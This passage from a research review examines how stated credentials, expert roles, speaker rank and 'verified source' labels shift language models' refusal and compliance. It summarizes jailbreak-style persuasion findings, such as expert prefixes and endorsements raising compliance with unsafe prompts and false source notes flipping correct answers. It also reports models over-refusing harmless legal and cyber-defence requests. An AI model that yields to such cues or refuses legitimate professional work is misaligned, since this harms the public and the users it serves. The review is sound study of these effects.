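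Keywords determined which prompts counted as authorized. The list included clear terms such as "authorized" and "blue team" (the defending side), but also "our network" and "competition", which don't show that anyone gave permission. A keyword filter also identified refusals, and it looked for warnings about misuse as well as statements of inability. When three of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the filter found them in 50%. If a statement of authorization leads a model to add a warning to an otherwise full answer, the filter would count that answer as a refusal.

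The rewriting test comes closer to a matched control, but it has a selection problem. The researchers say they rewrote prompts that the models had already refused. Because refusals vary from one run to the next, the models would have helped with some of those prompts on a second attempt without any change. The fall from 21.8% to 13.7% is only about 11 prompts, so even a little variation matters. Rerunning the original prompts would show how many refusals disappear by chance.

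The rewriting model also changed more than the authorization. In the paper's example, Llama refused a student's request for a tool for a competition try-out, to train the team's competitors. The rewritten request described the same tool but called the event a challenge and said the purpose was to improve the students' own skills. Llama answered this version, and the new purpose may have contributed to the change.

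### Legal roles added to harmless requests

The competition data alone is weak evidence that stating a role can backfire, and its models date from 2024. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, ran a cleaner test that included newer models. They gave 1,000 harmless but alarming-sounding requests to four small models, with and without a statement that the user was either a defence lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court. Courts and law firms might run models of this size on their own computers to keep case files confidential.

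In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Apertus 8B, stating that the user had a legal role increased refusals 2- to 20-fold. On average, the supreme-court role increased refusals more than the lawyer role did. Qwen 3 8B refused 21 of the 1,000 requests without a role, and adding a role made no significant difference.

The effect also appeared with real documents. The researchers split 200 criminal judgments from Switzerland's highest court into 1,652 paragraphs and asked the models to extract the key information. The supreme-court role raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% for English text, and from 19.0% to 40.3% across English, French and German. Gemma and Qwen refused almost none of the paragraphs, with or without the role.

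The effect of the supreme-court role on Apertus varied widely by language. When the researchers translated the harmless requests, the role multiplied Apertus's refusals by about 16 in French but slightly less than doubled them in German. The researchers checked the German answers by hand and confirmed that Apertus was complying. A user's standing is the same in both languages, so the effect must depend partly on how each model learned to refuse in each language.

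Students' choices about when to mention their authorization can't explain these results, because the researchers added the same role to every request. But they did not include a control with an unrelated occupation or a neutral sentence of the same length. A statement about defending criminals mentions crime as well as professional standing, and the earlier experiment with Qwen2.5 1.5B showed that alarming vocabulary alone can raise refusals of harmless requests. A useful comparison would be a user who claims to write courtroom novels, since that suggests crime without legal authority.

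The experiment also tested only harmless requests. It shows that an expert claim can increase over-refusal, but not what happens when someone with the same credential asks for something dangerous.

Models probably register a user's stated occupation. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) compared responses to the same professional questions from users who stated a relevant occupation and users who stated an unrelated one. An internal measure of the user's expertise was higher for nearly all the relevant occupations. The study did not measure refusals, but its result makes it less likely that models refuse professionals because they fail to register the profession.

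### False doctors in eating-disorder queries

People with eating disorders may hide their condition when they seek advice, so false credentials are a realistic danger in conversations about the subject. Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, tested three small models on 11,712 prompts about food. In 624 of these, the user claimed to be a doctor specializing in eating disorders, a claim the researchers treated as false.

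When users falsely claimed to be doctors, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 94.1% of prompts without refusing, compared with 47.6% when they made no false claim. The same claim lowered Gemma 2 9B's rate from 15.5% to zero, meaning it refused every prompt at least partially. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 42.5% to 27.6%. Pucci and colleagues conclude that false professional authority substantially increased Qwen's compliance, while Gemma continued to refuse.

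However, the two groups contained different requests. Every doctor prompt asked for a food recommendation or a meal plan. Of the 11,016 prompts without a false claim, 88% asked whether the user could eat a particular item, and Qwen refused 59% of those questions. The study's totals for each type of request allow a fairer comparison using only recommendations and meal plans.

| Model | Doctor claim | No false claim, all requests | No false claim, recommendations and meal plans only |
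|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94.1% | 47.6% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.6% | 42.5% | 29.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 15.5% | 6.6% |

On this comparison, Qwen answered slightly less often after the doctor claim, and Llama answered about equally often. Gemma's remaining difference may come from 96 comparison prompts that don't mention an eating disorder, since Gemma answered about 90% of all prompts of that kind without refusing. The large difference between Qwen and Gemma reflects how readily each model gives dietary advice, and is not good evidence that a false credential makes one model more likely to answer but not the other.

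### Rank between simulated speakers

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had models play both sides of a conversation between people of unequal rank, such as a school principal and a teacher. One speaker made an unsafe request, and the researchers measured how often the other complied. They tested both the higher-ranking and the lower-ranking speaker as the one making the request.

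All six models complied more often when the requester had the higher rank. The difference ranged from 2.0 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B (7.0% to 9.0%) to 3.7 in GPT-4.1 (6.1% to 9.8%). GPT-5's compliance rate rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. The difference changed little over 15 turns of conversation.

Reversing the ranks makes the requester the principal, but it also puts the responding model in the role of teacher. The model's subordinate role may explain the higher compliance, even if the requester's rank has no effect. To isolate that effect, an experiment could keep the responding model as a teacher and compare requests from a principal with requests from another teacher.

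Measurement error is also a concern with gaps this small. The automated judge agreed with human annotators in about 80% of cases. The researchers report that larger models show a smaller gap, but the gap they give for Llama 3.1 70B is 2.1 points in one analysis and 1.1 in another.

The study offers some support for the idea that models imitate deference, which should also appear when nothing harmful is at stake. In ordinary discussions about topics such as health and finance, higher-ranked speakers persuaded Llama 3.1 8B in 26.6% of conversations, compared with 20.5% for lower-ranked speakers. For GPT-5, the figures were 18.2% and 15.7%. Training after the initial fine-tuning had little effect on the harmful-compliance gap in Mistral 7B (3.6 and 3.4 points in the two versions tested), and the researchers infer that the gap comes mainly from pretraining and the conversation itself. This inference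 is tentative because they did not include a model that had only been pretrained in the comparison.

Telling GPT-5 to avoid the effect reduced harmful compliance to 0.2% for lower-ranking requesters and 0.3% for higher-ranking ones. This nearly removed the gap in percentage points, but mainly because GPT-5 refused almost everyone. The same instruction had a much smaller effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which complied with 5.3% and 6.8% of harmful requests, respectively.

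### Expert endorsements in an older benchmark

Evidence that appeals to experts weaken refusals dates to at least 2024. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) rewrote 440 unsafe instructions using 20 techniques, including authority endorsement and expert endorsement. Both raised compliance in all eight models tested on the rewrites. Expert endorsement raised it by 16 points (OpenChat 3.5) to 61 points (Gemma 7B).

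These increases are larger than the 10 points that authority added in the 2026 persuasion study, but expert endorsement may not be the main cause. Rewriting the instructions as logical appeals raised GPT-4o's compliance by 60 points, the same increase as expert endorsement. In Llama 3 70B, logical appeals raised it by 43 points and expert endorsement by 27. Each technique involved rewriting the whole instruction, so the new version could be longer, milder or more academic than the original. A matched control would have kept the persuasive passage and replaced the expert with an ordinary person.

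### How far baseline rates explain the differences

The rise from 25% to 35% in the persuasion study looks much larger than GPT-5's rise from 5.2% to 7.4% with rank. Percentage points are a poor scale for comparing them, because a model that almost always refuses has less room to show a change than one that is undecided. Odds are better suited to this. If the compliance rate is p₀ without the authority cue and p₁ with it, the odds ratio is

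$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

Authority made compliance more likely where the value is above 1 and less likely where it is below 1. In the last two rows, compliance means any response that was not a refusal.

| Comparison | Compliance without the cue, or with lower status | Compliance with the cue, or with higher status | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous scientist asks, three models | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
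| Higher-ranking requester, GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 1.5 |
| Higher-ranking requester, GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 1.7 |
| Famous developer vouches, GPT-4o mini | 32% | 72% | 5.5 |
| Stated authorization, cyber defence | 88.4% | 78.2% | 0.5 |
| Supreme-court role, English judgments, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 31.0% | 0.1 |

On this scale, the famous scientist and the higher-ranking requester had similar effects. An odds ratio of 1.6 would raise compliance from 50% to about 62%, but from 1% to only about 1.6%. If the effect carried over to requests that models nearly always refuse, authority alone would rarely make a model comply, although a determined user could try many times.

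The pilot result remains unusually large, so its cue, request or model must have mattered. Baseline rates can't explain the last two rows either, because a high starting rate leaves little room for compliance to rise but gives no reason for it to fall.

### Stated and implied authority

The way the prompt conveys authority is a more likely explanation for the change in direction. In the persuasion study, its pilot and the study of rank, authority came from an imagined scene, a third party's promise or an assigned role, never from the user simply stating a credential. In the cyber-defence and legal studies, users described who they were or what permission they had, and refusals rose. A model may treat a first-person credential as an attempt to justify a sensitive request, while a character in a scene can have authority without any visible attempt to do so.

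SORRY-Bench offers some evidence that models comply more when users seem to be experts. Rewriting unsafe instructions in technical language, which suggests expertise without claiming it, raised compliance by 8 to 19 points in all eight models. But the technical wording may also have made the harm harder to recognize, so the increase may not be due to the user's apparent expertise.

Explicit statements about the user can raise refusals in other settings too. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested eight models on requests for help with research misconduct. Rewriting the requests to state the requester's motivation raised refusals from 55% to 63% (95% confidence interval for the increase, 3.5 to 12.2 percentage points). This supports only the general point that revealing more about the user can make refusal more likely, because a motive for misconduct is incriminating,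 whereas a professional credential is meant to reassure.

Studies that implied the user's authority mostly used requests that models were supposed to refuse, while studies that stated the user's role used legitimate ones. Authority might therefore raise compliance with harmful requests and lower it with harmless ones, whether it is implied or stated. That would be bad for both the public and users, because signs of expertise would make dangerous material easier to get while hindering professionals with legitimate requests.

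An experiment could settle this by giving one set of models the same credential in three forms: a first-person claim, an endorsement by someone else, and a character in a scene. The experiment would pair each form with both harmful and harmless requests and use an unrelated occupation as the control. If the effect depends on the form, first-person claims should make the models refuse both kinds of request more often. If it depends on the request, all three forms should make them refuse harmless requests more often and harmful ones less often.

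### Subject, model and provider

The role's field may contribute to the difference. Network defenders have to use the vocabulary of attacks, and criminal lawyers have to use the vocabulary of violence and abuse, so a role in either field may make a request seem more like one about harm. A role in tax law or astronomy, where the vocabulary is less alarming, might not have this effect. None of the studies compared roles from different fields on equally sensitive requests.

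Model age alone can't explain the reversal. Llama 3.1 8B refused more often when the user stated a legal role, but complied more often with a higher-ranking speaker in a simulated conversation. Gemma 4 E4B, which is much newer than the models in the cyber-defence study, also refused more often when the user stated a legal role.

Model versions can differ sharply in how they respond to a stated purpose. *Beyond Simulations* tested prompts about eating disorders with and without a note that the answer was for a presentation. The note raised the share of harmful answers from 18% to 34% in GPT-5 and from 58% to 83% in GPT-5.1, but in GPT-5.2 the share went from 54% to 52%. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers about half the time with or without the note, so a model that shows no framing effect isn't necessarily safe.

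Sensitivity to framing also differs between providers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of the operator's standing instructions on 36 biology prompts. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. The researchers think that Anthropic's refusals depend largely on the service through which users reach the models, and less on the models themselves. If a separate filter decides what to refuse and ignores credentials, an expert claim will appear to have no effect even if the model behind the filter would respond to it. The experiment varied only the operator's instructions, so it did not test claims made by users.

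*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) tested the same seven persuasion principles as Meincke and colleagues and found that models differ in which ones affect them most. A model that resists one principle may still respond to another, and an average over several models can hide large differences in how strongly they respond to authority.

### Have models learned to distrust false credentials?

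Safety training may have taught models that people who claim authorization are often lying. As the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, this would be reasonable if malicious users state a credential more often than legitimate ones. Such training would also explain why an honest member of a defending team gets more refusals after mentioning the team. Without a way to verify identity, the model can assess the claim only by its wording.

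Two results from the legal study cast doubt on a simple version of this explanation. Besides the legal roles, Kucherenko and colleagues tested a familiar style of jailbreak that tells the model to disregard its restrictions. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite statement of a legal role than after the jailbreak. If they had mainly learned to recognize known attacks, they should have refused at least as often after the jailbreak. The supreme-court role also raised refusals more than the lawyer role on average, although attackers probably claim to be lawyers more often than to work for a supreme court.

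Models might instead have learned more broadly to refuse users who offer credentials alongside a sensitive topic, or they might be reacting only to the legal and criminal vocabulary. Comparing two equally prestigious credentials from the same field, one common in published jailbreaks and one rare, would help separate these possibilities. If models react to particular false claims, only the common credential should raise refusals, whereas both should if models react to credentials in general. A third prompt that mentions the field without claiming a credential would show whether the vocabulary alone is enough to raise refusals.

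## Telling the model to answer as an expert

Telling a model to answer as a chemist changes the kind of answer requested but, unlike the statement "I am a chemist", makes no claim about the user. The instruction therefore offers no credential to doubt, but also no reassurance about why the user is asking. If refusals depended only on the user's likely intent, an expert role should leave the refusal rate roughly unchanged. A fall would need another explanation, such as a stronger tendency to give a good answer or a persona that refuses less.

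### Nine prefixes and 440 unsafe prompts

An experiment described by a single author in an online post tests an expert role almost directly. The author put a short fixed text before each of the 440 unsafe prompts from the benchmark by Xie and colleagues and left the prompts unchanged. The author tested nine of these prefixes, plus a baseline without one, on six open-weight models, two each from OpenAI, Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). Sampling each combination 16 times at a temperature of 0.7 produced 422,400 responses. In the expert prefix, the author told the model to adopt the voice of someone with a doctorate and to be rigorous and precise.

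The table gives the median change in compliance relative to the baseline.

| Kind of prefix | OpenAI gpt-oss | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert voice, with rigour and precision | −30.0% | +18.5% | +40.5% |
| Request to slow down and stay calm | −27.6% | +5.7% | −9.2% |
| Offer of a favour in return | −34.0% | +5.6% | −8.6% |
| Claim that this is the only chance | −32.0% | −3.7% | +0.7% |
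| Flattery | −33.4% | −13.9% | −14.9% |
| Guilt | −40.7% | −15.2% | −13.7% |
| Threat to end the session | −34.0% | −13.1% | −36.3% |
| Urgency | −34.2% | −18.6% | −2.5% |
| Sentimental family story | −34.0% | −34.4% | −25.1% |

Only the expert prefix raised compliance reliably. Its average effect over all six models was statistically significant (p = 0.0024), but compliance rose in two model families and fell in the third. The effect was similar in the smaller and larger models, at 19.4% and 15.3%.

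In the OpenAI models, every prefix lowered compliance by about 28% to 41%, and the expert prefix had the second-smallest effect. Flattery and threats also lowered compliance, so the mention of expertise can't explain the drop. These models may become more cautious when any unusual sentence comes before a harmful request.

That makes the bare prompt a poor control. The request to stay calm is probably the most neutral of the nine prefixes, so it can serve as a rough alternative. Compared with it, the expert prefix lowered compliance by about 3% in the OpenAI models and raised it by about 12% in Llama and 55% in Qwen. The effect looks smaller in Llama and larger in Qwen than it does against the bare prompt.

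The post gives relative changes without the baseline rates, so the number of extra harmful answers is unclear. Its average relative standard error for this benchmark, 17.7%, gives a clue to those rates. If that is the ordinary standard error for one pass through 440 prompts, it corresponds to a compliance rate of about 7%, so at least some of the models must have complied rarely. If the OpenAI models were among them, their 30% fall would amount to about two fewer compliant responses per hundred prompts.

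As in the persuasion study, the repeats provide little evidence about other wordings. The result also may not carry over to current models, since the Llama and Qwen models date from 2024 and the OpenAI models from 2025.

### The role or the request for detail

The expert prefix combined a role with a demand for rigour and precision, and the demand alone could raise measured compliance. In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 70% of unsafe prompts, answers 20% vaguely and answers 10% in useful detail, and the grader counts only the detailed answers as compliance. If the demand for precision makes one in five of the vague answers detailed, measured compliance rises from 10% to 14%, a 40% relative increase, even though the model still refuses 70% of the prompts.

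Whether this happened depends on how the judge treated vague answers. The author used gpt-oss-120b as the judge because of limits on computing and cost. It was also one of the six models tested. Xie and colleagues had fine-tuned a judge for the benchmark and used more than 7,000 human labels to compare judge designs.

Chowdhury and colleagues come closest to testing a role separately from instructions about the answer. They divided each roleplay prompt into a role, a scenario and a closing block of task and output instructions, then tested all eight combinations. Across three models, the harmful compliance rate was 13.9% with none of these parts. The closing instructions alone added 12.5 percentage points, more than three times the 3.7 points added by the role alone. The scenario alone added 5.4 points.

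The parts also strengthened one another's effects. The scenario and closing instructions together produced 65.8% harmful compliance, compared with the 31.8% predicted by adding their separate effects. Adding the role to both raised compliance by another 12.4 points across four models, but the judge's labels were uncertain for roughly one response in six, and changing those labels could turn the rise into a fall. The roles came from professional settings such as academic analysis and military intelligence, but they were not plain statements of expertise.

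Refusal and harmful detail need separate scores because models can refuse two kinds of prompt equally often but give more harmful help on one of them. Models refused 23.6% of prompts with a role and a scenario, and 23.7% of prompts with a scenario and closing output instructions, but harmful compliance was 50.5% for the first combination and 65.8% for the second.

*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) compares a harmful question on its own, the same question with a professional role added, and the question rewritten as a task for that role. The rewritten version shifted the model's internal states out of the region linked to refusal. But rewriting the question also changed its wording, so the role may not have caused the shift.

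Roles chosen for other purposes seem to have little effect on refusals on average. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested 12 roles (eight subject experts, a critic, a helpful role, a compliant role and a safety monitor). Qwen2.5 7B refused an average of 59.4% of unsafe prompts across the 12 roles and 60.3% without a role. The refusal rates of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B changed by only 0.2 points.

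The safety monitor role raises those averages. Without it, the other 11 roles would average 0.4 to 1.6 points fewer refusals than the baseline, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5 7B, that is a relative rise in compliance of about 4%, a tenth of the rise that the expert prefix produced in the two Qwen models. This is consistent with the demand for rigour causing much of the prefix's effect, but the evidence is weak because the two experiments used different prompts and graders, and an average over 11 roles could hide a larger effect from a single role.

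### Do expert roles improve the answers?

People usually assign a model an expert role to get better answers, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In the prefix experiment, the expert prefix lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 12.0% relative to the baseline, the largest drop for any prefix. It also lowered scores on difficult science questions and Python tasks by less than 2%, which is within the noise. The author ran these accuracy tests only once.

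Hu and colleagues found that telling a model to answer as an expert lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering school and professional subjects. Accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with the shortest role descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. In one case, Mistral 7B correctly worked out the probability of rolling at least three with two dice, but got it wrong when told to answer as a mathematics expert.

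Some of the loss may come from how models present their answers. With matched expert roles, Llama 3.1 8B's score on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so forgetting facts is unlikely to explain the drop. The model may instead have stopped giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

Another model graded answers to open-ended tasks out of 10. Expert roles raised the science and technology score by 0.60 and lowered the coding score by 0.65. Hu and colleagues think the science role added structure, which the grading model favored, rather than knowledge. A safety judge with the same bias could rate an answer as more harmful just because it is well organized.

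A broader study, *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), found better results for expert roles. It tested nine open models on 27 tasks with objectively correct answers. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Most of the roles were a single short sentence, which may explain part of the contrast, since Hu and colleagues found that longer descriptions hurt performance more.

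The benefits depended little on matching the role to the subject. In many tasks, expert roles from an unrelated field worked about as well as roles from the right one, and each step closer to the task's field added only 0.2 points on average. Giving the model an irrelevant detail, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower its score by almost 30 points. If an experiment compares an expert role only with no role, its results could therefore reflect the extra sentence rather than the expertise.

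In medical triage, a role can change a model's default judgment. Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Paradox*, gave five medical models a one-sentence role and kept the task, the case and the sampling settings fixed. The roles of emergency physician and emergency nurse raised accuracy by about 20 points on emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 on primary-care cases. They conclude that a role acts as a prior, a leaning the model brings to every case, and doesn't guarantee expertise. An expert role might likewise make a model more inclined to answer without making it better at recognizing danger.

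Abdullahi and colleagues also varied the physician's manner separately from the profession. Telling models to answer as a cautious physician rather than a bold one led some to label more cases as emergencies and others to label fewer. Judge models generally preferred answers from medical roles on safety-critical questions. Clinicians who compared the reasoning in such answers reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgments.

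### Roles that raise refusals

Some roles make models refuse more. Hu and colleagues' safety monitor role raised refusals on one set of jailbreak prompts from 53.2% to 70.9%. This role also involves expertise, but in preventing harm, so the attitude a role implies may matter more than its level of skill. By contrast, the "compliant persona" direction that Zhong and Li used to suppress refusals implies willingness to help but no expertise.

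*Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a scientist as one of its protective roles. In Qwen3 8B, the scientist role had an average safety score of 78.5%, the same as the mother, father and school principal roles.

The effect of a role also depends on the model family. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that assigned personas generally reduced refusals in Qwen and Ernie but had weaker effects in Hunyuan. It tested stereotypes about social groups, so the similarity to the Qwen result in the prefix experiment is only suggestive. Hu and colleagues also tested two reasoning models that refused almost nothing even without a role, so there were almost no refusals for a role to remove.

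In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), personas affected refusals less in more capable models. The researchers tested 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability in 16 models, with nine paraphrases of each prompt. They suspect that earlier work overestimated persona effects. They studied false refusals in text-classification tasks, so they did not test whether an expert role helps someone get dangerous information.

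The effect of a role may also fade during a conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models the roles of fictional characters and tested them at intervals through dialogues of more than 100 rounds. At first, the models answered more unsafe requests than they did without a role, but also refused more safe ones. As the dialogues went on, the rate at which they refused unsafe requests moved back towards the rate without a role. If expert roles fade similarly, single-message tests would overstate their effect in long conversations.

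### What a clean comparison would hold fixed

A clean test would separate the role from the demand for detail by using four versions of each request: the bare request, one with the role, one with the demand for detail, and one with both. Write C for the compliance rate, with the first subscript for the role (R if present, 0 if not) and the second for the demand for detail (D or 0). The effects are then

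$$\text{role} = C_{R0} - C_{00}, \qquad \text{detail} = C_{0D} - C_{00},$$

$$\text{interaction} = (C_{RD} - C_{R0}) - (C_{0D} - C_{00}).$$

The prefix experiment compared only the version with both and the version with neither, so it measured the sum of all three effects and cannot separate them. The interaction needs its own estimate because Chowdhury and colleagues found that parts of a prompt can have a much larger effect together than separately.

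The request, the sampling settings and the position of the added text should stay the same throughout. Position matters because a role can have a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message, and Hu and colleagues found that this difference varied by model.

As with expert labels, the test also needs a neutral sentence of similar length added to the bare request, a beginner role, an expert role from an unrelated field, and several wordings of each addition.

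The judge should see the original request and the answer, but not the text added to the request, and should score refusal separately from the amount of harmful detail. If the expert role increases harmful detail without reducing refusals, it has made answers more dangerous but has not bypassed more refusals.

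## Text labelled as coming from an expert or a verified source

Labelling text as expert or verified comes closest to telling a model that it is receiving expert-level solutions, because the label describes the text rather than the user or the model. Researchers have tested such labels mostly on factual questions, where they can make models abandon correct answers. It is much less clear whether they also make models abandon refusals.

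### Why models rely on supplied text

A model's knowledge has gaps and goes out of date, so developers want it to use the text it is given. Many products search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. A model should also use the result when it calls a calculator, and rely on the answer key when it marks homework with one.

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open models 1,000 harmless factual questions. The models answered 4% to 10% correctly from memory, and 82% to 92% when the prompt included a document containing the answer. Accuracy fell to between 20% and 33% when the prompt also contained distracting documents. The model then has to work out which text to rely on, and a label such as "verified" seems to help.

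Following such a label can be reasonable even when it contradicts the model's own answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model is confident in its own with probability q, and a source that is right with probability r gives the other. If the model's errors and the source's are independent, the probability that the source is right is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,r}{(1-q)\,r + q\,(1-r)}.$$

With q at 90% and r at 95%, this is 68%, so the model should switch. With q at 99%, it is 16%, so the model should keep its answer. The model should switch only when the source's reliability, r, is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer, q. An unnamed "verified source" gives little information about r, so a model that follows it on a question it can already answer reliably gives the label too much weight.

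### A verified source with the wrong answer

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested how much models trust such labels by giving eight models trivia questions with two possible answers. They asked each question without a note, with a note attributing the correct answer to "the verified source", and with a note attributing the wrong answer to it. Among the questions a model answered correctly without a note, the flip rate is the share it got wrong when the note endorsed the wrong answer.

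In seven of the eight models, a note labelled as coming from a verified source changed 45% to 88% of correct answers to incorrect ones. For example, OLMo-3.1 first answered that humans have 24 ribs, then changed its answer to 22 when the note gave that number.

The researchers also had a user endorse the same wrong answer, claiming to be a domain expert and to be "pretty sure" of it. The last column compares the rise in wrong answers caused by the user with the rise caused by the source.

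| Model | Correct without a note | Flipped by the source note | Effect of the expert user, relative to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 90.6% | 87.5% | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 46.8% | 82.9% | 75% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 81.8% | 82.8% | Similar |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 77.1% | 65.4% | 26% |
| Gemma-4 26B | 90.0% | 62.9% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.9% | 44.9% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.1% | 44.7% | None (slightly fewer errors) |
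| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 96.9% | 0.6% | Neither had an effect |

OLMo-3.1's flip rate is hard to interpret because its 46.8% accuracy is no better than guessing between two answers. Many of its correct answers were probably lucky and therefore easy to flip. Grok-4.20's flip rate is easier to interpret, because the model was right 90.6% of the time without the note and still changed most of its correct answers when the note was added.

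Gemini-3.1-Pro is a real exception, since the same prompts affected every other model. Automatic scoring failed on about 23% of its responses, so its 0.6% figure covers only the rest. Google doesn't release the model's weights, so outside researchers can't examine its internals to find out why.

Stronger wording generally flipped more answers. In all five open models, a hedged note ("one source suggests...") had the smallest effect and a note citing a verified source had the largest, although between these two, stronger wording did not always have a larger effect. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time with the hedged note and 21% with a more assertive one. The rate rose to 66% with a weak mention of a verified source, and a more authoritative version added only one point.

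These wordings differ in certainty as well as authority. The hedged note used "might be" for the wrong answer, while the verified note stated it as fact. A matched control would attribute the same flat statement to an unverified source. The paper includes one example of this sort, which isn't enough to show how often crediting a verified source changes the answer. Qwen3.5 kept its correct answer about two French kings when a note asserted the wrong century without a source, but changed it when the note credited a verified source.

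The comparison with the expert user has a similar problem. The user was only "pretty sure" and made the claim after the question, while the source note came before it. In a later test on Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, the researchers used the same sentence for both and changed only the description of the speaker. The source still had more influence, but the gap between source and user was about 42% smaller in each model, so wording explains a good part of the difference.

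### Separating trust in sources from agreement with users

Agreeing with a user and deferring to a source could be the same habit inside a model. To find out, Kumar and Chopra fitted an activation direction for each. They averaged the model's activations over prompts where a source endorsed a wrong answer (μ_src), prompts where a user did (μ_usr) and prompts with no endorsement (μ_N). The directions are

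$$\hat{\mathbf v}_{\text{src}} = \frac{\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{src}} - \boldsymbol\mu_N}{\lVert \boldsymbol\mu_{\text{src}} - \boldsymbol\mu_N \rVert}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf v}_{\text{usr}} = \frac{\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{usr}} - \boldsymbol\mu_N}{\lVert \boldsymbol\mu_{\text{usr}} - \boldsymbol\mu_N \rVert}.$$

They then removed one direction at a time while the model answered. For an activation **h** and a direction **v** of length 1, the operation is

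$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h - \alpha\,(\mathbf h \cdot \mathbf v)\,\mathbf v.$$

The product **h** · **v** measures how much of the activation lies along the direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. If **h** is (3, 4) and **v** is (1, 0), then α = 1 removes all of the part along **v** and leaves (0, 4). Joad and colleagues used the same operation to remove refusal directions.

In Qwen3.5, removing a direction mainly reduced wrong answers endorsed by the type of cue it was fitted on. Removing the source direction cut wrong answers by 69.6 percentage points when a source had endorsed them and by 16.8 points when a user had. Removing the user direction cut them by 10.8 points when a source had endorsed them and by 41.6 points when a user had.

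The initial error rate was about 86% with the source cue and 59% with the user cue, so proportional reductions are fairer to compare. Removing the source direction eliminated about 81% of source-cued errors and 28% of user-cued ones. Removing the user direction eliminated about 13% of source-cued errors and 71% of user-cued ones. As a control, removing a direction associated with the model's usual assistant persona changed neither error rate by more than half a percentage point.

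The table gives the change in wrong answers, in percentage points, for the three models that support the distinction.

| Model | Source direction removed: source cue | Source direction removed: user cue | User direction removed: source cue | User direction removed: user cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | −69.6 | −16.8 | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | −77.5 | +8.4 | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | −64.3 | −37.2 | 0.0 | −33.8 |

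The separation is incomplete in OLMo-3.1. Removing the model's source direction reduced user-cued errors at least as much as removing its user direction did, but removing the user direction had no effect on source-cued errors.

These differences are surprising because the two directions are nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 in Qwen3.5 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS. Removing one direction leaves √(1 − c²) of the other's length, where c is their cosine similarity. That is 41% in Qwen3.5 and 10% in GPT-OSS. The researchers suggest that both directions mostly represent that someone has endorsed an answer, and that the small remainder depends on who endorsed it. They present this as an interpretation because they did not isolate the shared part. The GPT-OSS result in particular needs independent replication. The researchers' own check on held-out questions gave similar rates, but they kept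 only summary figures from it.

A separate intervention supports the same distinction. The researchers isolated the difference between source and user activations across all the words of the cue, then shifted the activations towards the user without changing the prompt. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two cues in Qwen3.5, GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1. Shifting the activations towards the source made the models follow the user more.

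OLMo-2 and Gemma-4 don't fit the pattern. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction cut source-cued errors by 70.1 points, slightly more than the 65.9-point cut from removing the source direction, so the test can't separate trust in sources from the model's general persona. Gemma-4 readily followed the verified source, but the researchers found no direction that controlled this. Removing a more general authority direction lowered its wrong answers only from 58.7% to 55.8%. That direction seems to represent the presence of an endorsement without determining whether Gemma-4 follows it. A method that works on Qwen3.5 may therefore fail on another model that is just as easily misled.

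The position of the label also matters, because labels on pasted solutions would often appear inside a document. When the researchers moved the endorsement from a note into a block of retrieved text, Qwen3.5's rate of wrong answers fell from 84.9% to 41.0%, and GPT-OSS's from 98.4% to 70.3%. Removing the source direction still cut errors by 23 to 31 percentage points across four models when the endorsement was in the retrieved text. Those reductions are the largest among the layers tried, so they probably overstate the typical effect.

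### Higher rank, larger effect

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) gave 11 open models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by one line saying what a person thought the answer was. The person had one of four levels of expertise, ranging in medicine from first-year student to board-certified physician. Nothing else in the line changed, so this tests the effect of expertise more cleanly than the trivia notes do.

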